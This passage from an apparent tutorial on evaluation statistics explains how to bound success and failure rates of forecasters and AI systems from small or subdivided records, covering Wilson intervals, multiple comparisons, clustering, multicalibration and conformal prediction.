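The choice of method matters for small subclasses, such as the four run-offs in the last row. A simpler formula puts the observed rate in place of r under the square root. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for tests with many questions, where it works well. For the run-offs it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though four correct answers can't show that the forecaster never fails. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the record, gives the same interval because every new sample also consists of correct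 answers.

Arawjo (2026) simulated many small tests of AI systems in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Based on the results, the paper recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes/no success rate with 15 to 100 cases and warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100. Arawjo's software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 cases, so it would report none for the run-offs.

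Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases, because the width shrinks with the square root of n. The interval for local elections extends about 8 points either side of 79%. Reducing that to 4 points would take about 400 elections, and 2 points about 1,600. Measures more complicated than a success rate can behave differently. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the number of cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the details of the study, and that the choice of measure had a strong effect.

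### Certifying on the lower bound

A certificate is a claim that other people will rely on, such as "this forecaster is right about at least 75% of local elections". The observed rate of 79% is above that threshold, but the interval extends down to 70%. The user described earlier, who would act on any success rate above 75%, therefore needs more evidence to be 95% confident that the forecaster meets her standard.

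Certifying on the observed rate also gives the developer of a mediocre system a reason to collect very little data. Suppose the standard is 80% and the system's true rate is 75%, so it should be refused. It has a 53% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 cases right, but only about a 15% chance of getting at least 80 of 100 right. Requiring the lower bound to reach 80% removes the advantage of a small sample, since even ten correct answers out of ten have a Wilson lower bound of only 72%.

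The lower bound of a 95% interval is a little stricter than 95% confidence requires, because half of the 5% risk of error is at the upper end. An assessor who needs only the lower bound can use 1.645 instead of 1.96, which raises the lower bound for local elections from 70% to 72%. To show that a system is bad, the assessor needs the upper bound. For armed conflicts it is 44%, so 50 cases are enough to show that the forecaster does worse than a coin toss.

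Someone who only wants to know how confident to be in one forecast should stay close to 79% rather than use the lower bound, since the true rate could be higher as well as lower. Certification requires more caution because certifying a bad system usually does more harm than asking for more data on a good one.

### Runs without a failure

The calculation is simplest for a system that has not failed yet. If the failure rate in a subclass is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, an assessor needs a run so long that a system with failure rate p would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

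(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Consecutive successes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the number of cases needed is roughly 3/p. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many cases.

Good systems often fail such a test. A system with a failure rate of 1% is well inside a 5% limit, but it has only a 55% chance of getting 59 cases right in a row. Good systems pass more often if the test is longer and tolerates some failures. Allowing up to four failures in 181 cases gives the same protection against a system at the 5% limit, and the 1% system passes 96% of the time. Miller recommends doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before running a test to check whether it is large enough to answer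 the question.

The assessor has to set the number of cases and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. A test that allows one failure in 93 cases rules out a 5% failure rate about as well as a test that allows none in 59. But suppose an assessor plans the 59-case test, sees one failure and decides to continue to 93. A system with a failure rate of exactly 5% then has a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from about 5% to 7.5%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, has a checklist that covers how evaluators decided on the sample size and whether they could stop when they liked the result.

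### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems have to be far more reliable than any of these tests can show. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

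In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Such software runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would have to wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, one failure would give only a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

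Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer should expect after a perfect test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the software has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An observer with a good reason to expect reliability can be more optimistic, but the test then adds little to that expectation. An observer who concludes after 1,000 hours that the software has an even chance of lasting a million must essentially have believed that before the test.

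Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests in two ways. One was to extrapolate from the software's improvement as they removed faults. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% of inputs over six stages of repair. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that engineers needed to remove would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairs bring diminishing returns because engineers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

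The other way was to have separate teams write versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, independently of one another, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Similarly, agreement between two AI forecasters isn't necessarily strong confirmation, since both may fail on the same hard questions.

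The replies to these papers mostly accepted the arithmetic but disagreed about what should follow from it. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective by Littlewood and Strigini (2011), describes two opposed camps. Some practitioners think that numerical claims about design faults waste effort and tempt people to delude themselves. Others defend certifying aircraft software by how its makers developed it, on the grounds that testing is infeasible. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a dispute about which practices give better protection is a dispute about how often accidents will happen, so it can't avoid probabilities.

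Ladkin (2005) would give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its most demanding safety level, even though it acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and it has shifted as computing has become cheaper. Butler and Finelli had already noted an exception for systems that act rarely but can run quickly in tests. A system that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only about 16 days of testing. An image classifier with a large stock of labelled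 pictures may also be quick to test, but a forecaster cannot be, because its forecasts can't be checked until the events happen.

When it is easy to test many cases, the main doubt is whether the test environment is realistic and the answers are marked correctly. The automatic question system described earlier got about 5% of outcomes wrong, so no number of its questions could show a failure rate below 1% unless someone corrected the outcomes.

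### Rare failures with very large costs

Even a precise success rate is a poor guide to expected loss if a few failures do most of the harm. Suppose a system is right in 99% of cases in each of two subclasses. In the first, every mistake costs $100, so the expected loss is $1 per prediction. In the second, 99 out of 100 mistakes cost $100 and the other costs $1 million, so the expected loss is about $101 per prediction. A record of 1,000 predictions from the second subclass has a 90% chance of containing no million-dollar mistake, in which case it will look just like a record from the first.

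This example has only two sizes of mistake. Losses have a fat tail when very large ones, though rare, account for much of the total. Suppose each mistake causes a loss of at least one unit, and the chance that the loss exceeds x units is x⁻¹·¹. The average loss is then 11 units, but half of it comes from mistakes that each lose more than 1,000 units, and only about one mistake in 2,000 is that large. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, such a mistake happens about once in 200,000 predictions, and an assessor would need about 600,000 predictions for a 95% chance of seeing even one. In most shorter records, the average loss per mistake will be below the true average of 11 units.

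An assessor can count severe failures separately and bound their rate. If 2,995 predictions contain no severe failure, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Whether this is reassuring depends on the largest possible loss. If a severe failure could cost at most $10 million, the expected loss from such failures is below $10,000 per prediction, at the same confidence. If the user limits the possible loss on every transaction to $5,000, the bound falls to $5. When costs are fat-tailed, limiting the stakes is often much easier than collecting enough cases.

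### Testing many subclasses

The figure of 59 successes allows a 5% risk of certifying one subclass wrongly. Suppose an assessor tests 20 separate subclasses, and the system's failure rate in each is exactly at the limit, so none should pass. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the developer then advertises whichever subclasses passed, users will see only the lucky ones.

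The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the permitted risk per test is 0.25%, and the number of consecutive successes needed rises from 59 to 117 (ln 0.0025 / ln 0.95, rounded up). The risk of any false pass is then at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

With the correction, twenty subclasses need 2,340 cases instead of 1,180. The correction also makes good systems more likely to fail the test. A system with a 1% failure rate has only a 31% chance of passing with 117 cases, compared with 55% with 59. The assessor can raise that chance by using a longer test that allows some failures. Dividing the record more finely thus leaves fewer cases in each subclass while increasing the number each subclass needs.

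Arawjo finds the Bonferroni correction too cautious when comparisons share items, as when several models answer the same questions, and recommends other methods. Those methods help very little when subclasses have no cases in common. The Šidák correction, which is exact for independent tests, also requires 117 cases. Overlapping subclasses need the methods in the next section.

A hospital that chose one subclass before seeing any results, and will use the system only there, can reasonably skip the correction and ask for only 59 cases. Anyone who picks a subclass because the system did well in it needs the correction, even if the certificate mentions only that subclass.

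### Cases that succeed or fail together

All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the forecaster's 100 local elections took place on ten election days, ten on each. If one party did unexpectedly well on a given day, the forecaster may have been wrong about many of that day's elections for the same reason.

Miller shows how to allow for this with clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between cases in the same group to the usual formula. When every group has m cases and any two cases in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the success rate is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A record of n cases is therefore worth about

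n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which is its effective sample size. With n = 100, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this is 100/5.5, or about 18. Using 18 in place of 100, the interval for local elections widens from 70–86% to roughly 56–92%, and the record barely shows that the forecaster is better than a coin toss.

The assessor needs more election days, because more forecasts about the same ten would hardly help. With 1,000 forecasts in total and the same correlation, the effective sample size would be 19.8, and further forecasts about those days could never raise it above 20. The correlation is also hard to estimate from only ten days, so a cautious assessor might count each day as a single case.

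In practice, the effect can be large, but it varies by test. Miller compared clustered standard errors with ordinary ones on three tests, using results from Anthropic's models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times as large, so each question provided roughly a ninth as much information as an independent one. On a mathematics test that repeats its questions in several languages, the clustered error was nearly twice as large. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

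Asking a system the same question several times doesn't produce several cases either. Repeated answers reduce the uncertainty from the system's inconsistency but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking every question twice reduces the variance of the estimated success rate by a third. No number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds, the same reduction that tripling the number of questions would give.

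Repeating each question helps more in some subclasses than in others. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which language models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on each question about simple tables but did much better on some of these questions than on others. They were less consistent on each question about logical fallacies, so repeating those questions would help more.

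An assessor checking whether an update has made a system worse in a subclass needs fewer cases if both versions answer the same questions and the assessor analyses the difference in their scores on each question. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the comparison when the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

### Pulling small subclasses towards the overall rate

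For a subclass with very few cases, such as the four local run-offs, the observed rate is often a poor guess. Partial pooling combines a subclass's own record with the rate in a larger class. A simple version adds C imaginary cases with the larger class's success rate, m:

estimate = (k + Cm)/(n + C).

If C is 20 and m is the forecaster's overall rate of 90%, the estimate for run-offs is (4 + 18)/24, or about 92%. If m is instead the 79% rate for local elections, the estimate is (4 + 15.8)/24, or about 83%. The second estimate is more believable because run-offs are probably more like other local elections than like economic indicators. The imaginary cases affect the estimate less as a subclass gains real ones.

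Pooling can hide a subclass in which the system fails. Suppose the forecaster had answered only ten questions on armed conflicts and got three right. With C = 20 and m = 90%, the pooled estimate would be (3 + 18)/30, or 70%. The Wilson interval for three out of ten runs from 11% to 60%, so even ten questions provide evidence against a rate as high as 70%. With the actual record of 15 out of 50, the pooled estimate would be 47%, still above the observed rate of 30%.

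The fault is in the choice of C, which reflects an assumption about how much subclasses differ. With an overall rate of 90%, choosing C = 20 means assuming that subclass rates typically lie within about 6 or 7 points of it. A gap of 60 points shows that this assumption is badly wrong for this forecaster. Statistical models can instead estimate the variation from the data. NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which do this for differences between questions. When their assumptions held, these models gave similar estimates of accuracy with narrower intervals, and they provide some ways to check those assumptions.

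Pooling results across subclasses can't reveal much about a type of subclass that is rare in the data, and dangerous subclasses are often rare. It is therefore safer to certify a subclass only on its own results, and to use pooled estimates to decide how confident to be in a single prediction or where to collect more cases.

### Guidance for AI evaluations

Many evaluators report no measure of uncertainty. Arawjo cites a survey that found that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviews studies of AI in hiring and finds that 21 of 28 reports of results gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary.

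In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against extending a result beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure. *Evaluation Cards* goes further and asks evaluators how they handled multiple comparisons and cases that were not independent. When a record is divided into subclasses, those two questions matter at least as much as the confidence interval.

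A newer problem arises when a second AI system marks the answers. Evaluators commonly check the marker against a small sample of human judgements, report high agreement, and then analyse its marks as though people had given them. Arawjo's simulations show that this can produce false findings even when agreement is high. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was about 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually call almost perfect. With yes/no marks, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it. The marker's errors may favour one system or one kind of answer, and collecting more marks then makes the result look more precise without reducing the bias.

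Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a sample marked by people to correct the AI marker's results. Suppose the AI marker passes 88% of 1,000 predictions. People then check a random 100 of these and pass 84%, where the marker passed 90%. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the 6-point difference from 88% and gives 82%. The interval around this estimate has to allow for the uncertainty in the difference, which comes from only 100 cases. The checked cases also have to be chosen at random, so an assessor who sends people only the doubtful ones can't use the method in this form.

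## Checking many overlapping subclasses at once

Subclasses often overlap. For example, an election can be both local and without published polls. An assessor could avoid overlaps by scoring every combination of features separately, but ten yes/no features make 1,024 combinations, and the invented forecaster has only 1,000 resolved predictions, less than one per combination on average. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods that keep the broad subclasses and count one case in several of them. Multicalibration does this for predicted probabilities, and some versions of conformal prediction do it for ranges or sets of possible answers.

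### What multicalibration requires

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* as a protection against discrimination. They imagine a bank whose model gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average, the model is calibrated for the community, but it gives too low a probability to members who are very likely to repay. A multicalibrated model would also have to be calibrated for smaller groups, such as members with steady jobs, if the bank's data identify them.

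Let C be the chosen collection of groups, oᵢ the outcome of case i (1 for yes, 0 for no), and α the permitted error. For a group S and a probability v, let S_v be the members of S to which the predictor gives v. The predictor is α-multicalibrated on C if

|average of oᵢ over S_v − v| ≤ α, for every S in C and every v.

The full definition lets the predictor fail on a fraction α of each group, because some of the sets S_v will contain too few cases to judge. It also compares predictions with the true probabilities of the outcomes, which nobody can observe. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that in a large group, using the observed outcomes instead makes little difference.

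Multiaccuracy, a weaker condition than multicalibration, requires only that the average prediction in each group be about right. Suppose every case in a group has a 50% chance of a yes. A predictor that gives 100% to half the cases and 0% to the rest is multiaccurate for that group but far from multicalibrated.

Gopalan and Hu describe multicalibration as a form of indistinguishability. Suppose someone replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones, drawn using the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated, a person who sees only the predictions, the outcomes and which cases belong to a given group in C cannot tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

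As with any subclass, somebody must be able to identify these groups before the outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a mayor who complains that a forecaster was too pessimistic about her rainy city's sunny days. Her complaint does not show that the forecasts were faulty, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

### Finding and correcting the gaps

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that makes a predictor multicalibrated. In outline, it works as follows.

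1. Choose the groups and the permitted error, and divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bands of probability.
2. For each group and band, compare the average prediction with how often the outcome was yes. Skip combinations with too few cases.
3. If a gap is larger than the permitted error, shift all the predictions in that combination by the size of the gap.
4. Return to step 2 with the new predictions, and stop when no gap is too large.

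Suppose the invented forecaster gave the incumbent an 80% chance of winning in each of 400 elections. The assessor allows an error of up to 5 percentage points and checks four groups: local elections, national elections, elections with a recent poll and elections without one.

| Kind of election | Questions | Incumbent won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no recent poll | 120 | 74 | 62% |
| Local, recent poll | 40 | 36 | 90% |
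| National, no recent poll | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| National, recent poll | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| All | 400 | 320 | 80% |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall. The largest gap between predicted and actual win rates is in elections without a recent poll, where incumbents won 104 of 160, or 65%. The assessor therefore lowers those 160 predictions from 80% to 65%, which reduces the Brier score over all 400 questions from 0.160 to 0.151.

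This correction makes some predictions worse. For national elections without a poll, the forecaster's 80% was 5 points too high, and the new figure of 65% is 10 points too low. In the next round, the assessor checks the national elections that now have a prediction of 65% as a separate combination, finds the error, and raises those 40 predictions to 75%. She also raises the predictions for elections with a recent poll from 80% to 90%. The largest remaining gap is about 3 points, for local elections without a poll, so she stops. The Brier score is now 0.144.

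The algorithm has to stop, like the procedure for reconciling two models' forecasts, because every correction lowers the Brier score on the record. Correcting a combination that contains a share m of all cases and has a gap of g lowers the score by mg², which for the first correction was 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.009. If the assessor skips combinations with less than 1% of the cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The score started at 0.16 and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 6,400 corrections.

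For these steps, the assessor needs to know only each question's features, the forecaster's prediction and the outcome, so she could check a system whose inner workings she can't see, such as one she can use only through a company's website. She can also stop after step 2 and report the gaps without correcting them. If she does correct them, her certification covers the forecaster together with her corrections, and the corrections may do harm if the company later changes the system.

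The bands in step 1 are necessary because tiny changes in predictions can greatly change calibration measured at exact values. A forecaster that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half the outcomes are yes. Suppose it instead said 50.001% whenever the outcome was going to be yes and 49.999% otherwise. Its predictions would be practically the same, but its calibration error would be almost 50 points, because the event would always happen at 50.001% and never at 49.999%. Grouping all predictions from 45% to 55% into one band removes this error.

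### Groups that nobody recorded

The algorithm can find only groups defined by the recorded features. If nobody had recorded whether each election had a recent poll, the assessor would have found that incumbents won 110 of the 160 local elections and lowered all of those predictions to 69%. The new prediction would be about 7 points too high for local elections without a poll and 21 points too low for those with one. The corrected forecaster would still pass every check on local and national elections.

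Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the extreme case, the bank's only information about an applicant is whether they belong to the poor community, and multicalibration then adds nothing to ordinary calibration within the community. More data about the same features would not help. The method also treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so if those outcomes are biased, the corrections will reproduce the bias.

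### How much data multicalibration needs

Checking a finished system takes much less data than correcting it. An assessor who fixes the groups and bands beforehand can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of error among her checks and remains valid when the groups overlap. Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. By this bound, a single check needs 738 cases to estimate a frequency to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. To make 10,000 such checks with the same overall confidence, she needs 2,580 cases in each combination of group and band, only about 3.5 times as many, and one case can count towards several groups.

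Correcting the predictions is harder because each correction changes which cases fall in which band. The assessor then chooses her later checks partly by outcomes she has already seen, which can make the corrected predictions look better than they are. She could collect new data for every round, but this would be very expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead used techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any single case can affect the corrections. Their guarantee still requires a number of cases proportional to

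log|C| / (α^5.5 γ^1.5),

where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. With 1,000 groups, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, this is about 70 million cases, ignoring constants. The number of groups matters much less than the permitted error. A million groups would only double the figure, but halving α would multiply it by 45.

Later methods need far fewer cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the best possible method needs about 1/ε³ cases for a permitted error of ε, compared with about 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

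| Permitted error | Ordinary calibration | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Ordinary calibration needs little data because a forecaster can achieve it by always predicting the average outcome. For some collections of groups, a multicalibrated forecaster has to estimate the probabilities of many different kinds of case, which takes more data.

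The difference in growth disappears if the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. With k groups, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of membership, and one can estimate the frequency in each combination separately from about 2ᵏ/ε² cases in total. This total is large even for a moderate number of groups. For ten groups and an error of 0.05, it is about 410,000 cases, many more than the 8,000 in the table.

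These figures are also too low for small subclasses, because *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* multiplies the error in each subclass by its share of all cases. A permitted error ε of 0.05 therefore allows an average gap of 50 points in a subclass that makes up a tenth of the cases. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points there, ε must be 0.005, which makes 1/ε³ 8 million.

### Predictions made in sequence

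A live forecaster must make each prediction without knowing the outcomes of later questions, and the kinds of question may change along the way. Existing methods can keep total calibration error over T predictions to about T^(2/3), whatever pattern the outcomes follow. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no method can do substantially better in general.

To see where T^(2/3) comes from, suppose a forecaster knows the true chance of each event but rounds its predictions to one of m values. Rounding adds an error of up to about T/m. Luck adds about √(mT), because the observed frequency at each value will differ from the true chance. For 1,000 predictions, the two errors are equal at m = 10, where each is about 100, or T^(2/3). The average error per prediction is then around 0.1 or 0.2, even though the forecaster knew all the true chances. An error of that size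 in a record this long therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster is bad.

For ordinary calibration, a forecaster can do slightly better than T^(2/3) by deliberately biasing some predictions so that errors cancel. Three groups are enough to defeat this strategy: predictions well above the true chance, well below it, and close to it. Errors in opposite directions then fall into different groups and no longer cancel. These groups do not overlap, so the difficulty comes from defining groups by the predictions themselves. A similar result holds for groups that depend only on the questions, but it requires a number of groups that grows slowly with T.

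### MCGrad and multicalibration in practice

Multicalibration remained mostly theoretical until recently, partly because users had to list the groups. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Meta that needs only a list of features. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that fits small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. MCGrad gives the trees both the features of each case and the original model's prediction, so a tree can find a group such as "users over 60 for whom the model predicts a probability above 70%" and adjust the predictions there. It repeats this with the adjusted predictions until another round would no longer improve results on data it has set aside.

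Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, mostly from a US census survey, using logistic regression as the original model. On a large collection of groups that they had not specified to any method, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 1.4% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. This comparison favours MCGrad because the older algorithm corrects only the groups it receives. On a short list of groups that the older algorithm received, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the older algorithm reduced it by 36%. Another method that received the list reduced the error by 51%.

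The error measure reflects the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, not the size of the gap between predicted and actual success rates. A gap of 5 points can be 20 standard deviations in a large group and only two in a small one. A 56% reduction in this measure therefore doesn't mean the largest gap shrank by 56%. An assessor who wants to know how wrong the predictions are would also have to measure the gaps.

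Meta also reports results from its own products, which nobody outside the company seems to have checked. In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling, a simple adjustment, on 24 of them. On another platform, it reduced calibration error for 86% of 120 models. But at the 90th percentile, calibration error was 8% higher with MCGrad, and 26% higher in a later set of 65 models. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes by the engineers, such as drawing training and test data from different populations. MCGrad sets aside some of the training data to decide when to stop, so that check can't detect a mismatch with the test data.

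Multicalibration may not always be worth the effort. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen and colleagues, 2024) cites as motivation a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that a system for managing high-risk patients was calibrated differently for different racial groups. But Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, report that in Hansen and colleagues' experiments, models with ordinary calibration were sometimes better multicalibrated than models trained on less data so that some could be set aside for a separate correction step. Isotonic regression, one ordinary calibration method, adjusts all predictions along a single rising curve, regardless of group.

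In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a flexible model often predicted more accurately overall than a simple linear one but had larger errors in some groups. However, Ye and Li also found a trade-off between calibration and accuracy when data are limited, because after many rounds the corrections start to fit chance patterns in the record, so they recommend stopping early. I think an assessor should therefore search for gaps first, and correct the predictions only if the gaps are large enough to affect decisions and remain on new data.

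### Carrying the result to a new population

Multicalibration gives some protection when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the share of local elections rises from 40% to 80%, while elections of each kind stay the same. The invented forecaster's original predictions would be too high by an average of 7.5 points, because incumbents do worse in local elections. The corrected predictions would be too high by an average of only 2 points. The correction helps because the shift changes only the relative weights of two checked groups. If the average error is small in both groups, it stays small under any weighting of them.

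Ye and Li state this condition more generally, using the ratio of how common each kind of case is in the new population to how common it was in the old one. The guarantee carries over well if the functions that the correction method used to look for errors can closely reproduce this ratio. An assessor doesn't have to know in advance which new population the system will face, so one correction can serve several hospitals or countries. But the method provides no protection if the new elections differ mainly in a feature nobody recorded, such as whether the incumbent had been in a scandal.

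The guarantee also requires the relation between the features and the outcome to stay the same. If voters everywhere have turned against incumbents, every group's old frequencies are wrong. Detecting such a distribution shift requires recent outcomes or other evidence about the new cases.

### Conformal prediction

When a prediction is a number or a choice among many options, a range or set of answers can be more useful than a single answer. Conformal prediction turns the output of almost any model into a range or set that contains the truth at a stated rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version, split conformal prediction. In the following example, the user wants ranges that contain the true turnout in 90% of elections.

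1. Take 99 resolved elections that nobody used to build the forecaster.
2. For each, calculate how far the forecaster's turnout prediction was from the actual turnout.
3. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 6 percentage points.
4. For a new election, add and subtract 6 points. If the forecaster predicts a turnout of 58%, the range is 52% to 64%.

If the new election is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 elections was equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. This is true however the forecaster works and however bad it is, although a bad forecaster will have very wide ranges.

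For an election with several candidates, the score in step 2 can be one minus the probability the forecaster gave the winner. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the answer set for a new election contains every candidate the forecaster gives a probability of at least 15%. A set with one name is more informative than a set with four. The method is less useful for yes/no questions, because the set "yes or no" is always right but uninformative.

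The 90% is an average over all cases, so it can hide poor results within a subclass, just as an overall success rate can. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

If the groups do not overlap, one can run the method separately in each, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group then has its own margin and guarantee. But each group needs at least nine cases for a 90% guarantee, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the method returns an infinite range. The four local run-offs are too few for any of these guarantees.

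### Why coverage for every case is impossible

A patient would like a predicted range that is right 95% of the time for people who match her in every feature the doctor has recorded. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If a feature such as weight varies continuously, no earlier patient will match her exactly, so the data can't rule out that people exactly like her respond very differently from people almost like her. To keep the guarantee whichever is true, a method has to give ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

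Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subclass that contains at least a tenth of the population. Ranges with 99.5% coverage overall meet it, because they miss at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if all the misses fell in one subclass with a tenth of the population, they would make up only 5% of it. These ranges would usually be much wider than ordinary 95% ranges, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. For subclasses as small as 1% of the population, the overall coverage would have to be 99.95%.

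It is unreasonable to ask any system, opaque or not, for a guarantee that covers every subclass of a certain size, because some of those subclasses are very strange. With continuous features, someone could define a subclass that collects wrong predictions from across the population, and no method can rule out that such a subclass exists without making assumptions. Hu similarly defines a group as the people whom a predictor gets wrong.

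The same limit applies to probabilities. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome given a case's exact features. For a yes/no question, that average is the probability of a yes, so the record alone cannot establish a single case's true probability to a useful precision. An assessor can avoid the limit by assuming, for example, that similar cases have similar probabilities, but she needs a reason to believe the assumption.

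### Guarantees for a limited collection of subclasses

The assessor can again get useful guarantees by limiting the collection of subclasses. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction by calculating a margin for each sufficiently large subclass and using the widest one that applies to the new case. If the margin is 8 points for local elections and 10 for elections without a poll, a local election without a poll gets a margin of 10. With a small adjustment for sampling error, this method guarantees the stated coverage in every subclass of the collection, even when subclasses overlap.

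The width of the ranges depends on how flexible the collection of subclasses is. Barber and colleagues measure this by the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the subclasses can divide in every possible way. If each case has ten numerical features, and the subclasses are all the sets of cases within some distance of a chosen point, the VC dimension is 11. For the ranges to be close to the best of their kind, the VC dimension has to be well below δn/(log n)², where n is the number of held-out cases and δ is the smallest subclass's share. With δ = 0.1, this bound is about 2 for 1,000 cases and 75 for 100,000. These figures ignore an unspecified constant, but they suggest that even a modest-looking collection can need a very large record. If the VC dimension is about twice the number of cases or more, the earlier impossibility result applies again, at least for methods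 whose guarantee covers all exchangeable data.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that taking the widest margin can give ranges far wider than necessary and can be infeasible to compute. Their method assigns each group an amount and sets a case's margin by adding the amounts for every group the case belongs to. An earlier method by Christopher Jung and colleagues also did this, but its coverage could fall well short of the target even with fairly large samples.

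In the basic version of the newer method, coverage in each group is never below the target and exceeds it by at most the number of groups divided by the product of (n + 1) and the group's share of the population. With a 90% target, 20 groups and 10,000 cases, coverage in a group with a tenth of the population is between 90% and 92%. With only 1,000 cases, the limit on the excess is 20 points, so the ranges may be wider than necessary. A randomised version hits the target exactly, but two users with the same data and the same question may get different ranges.

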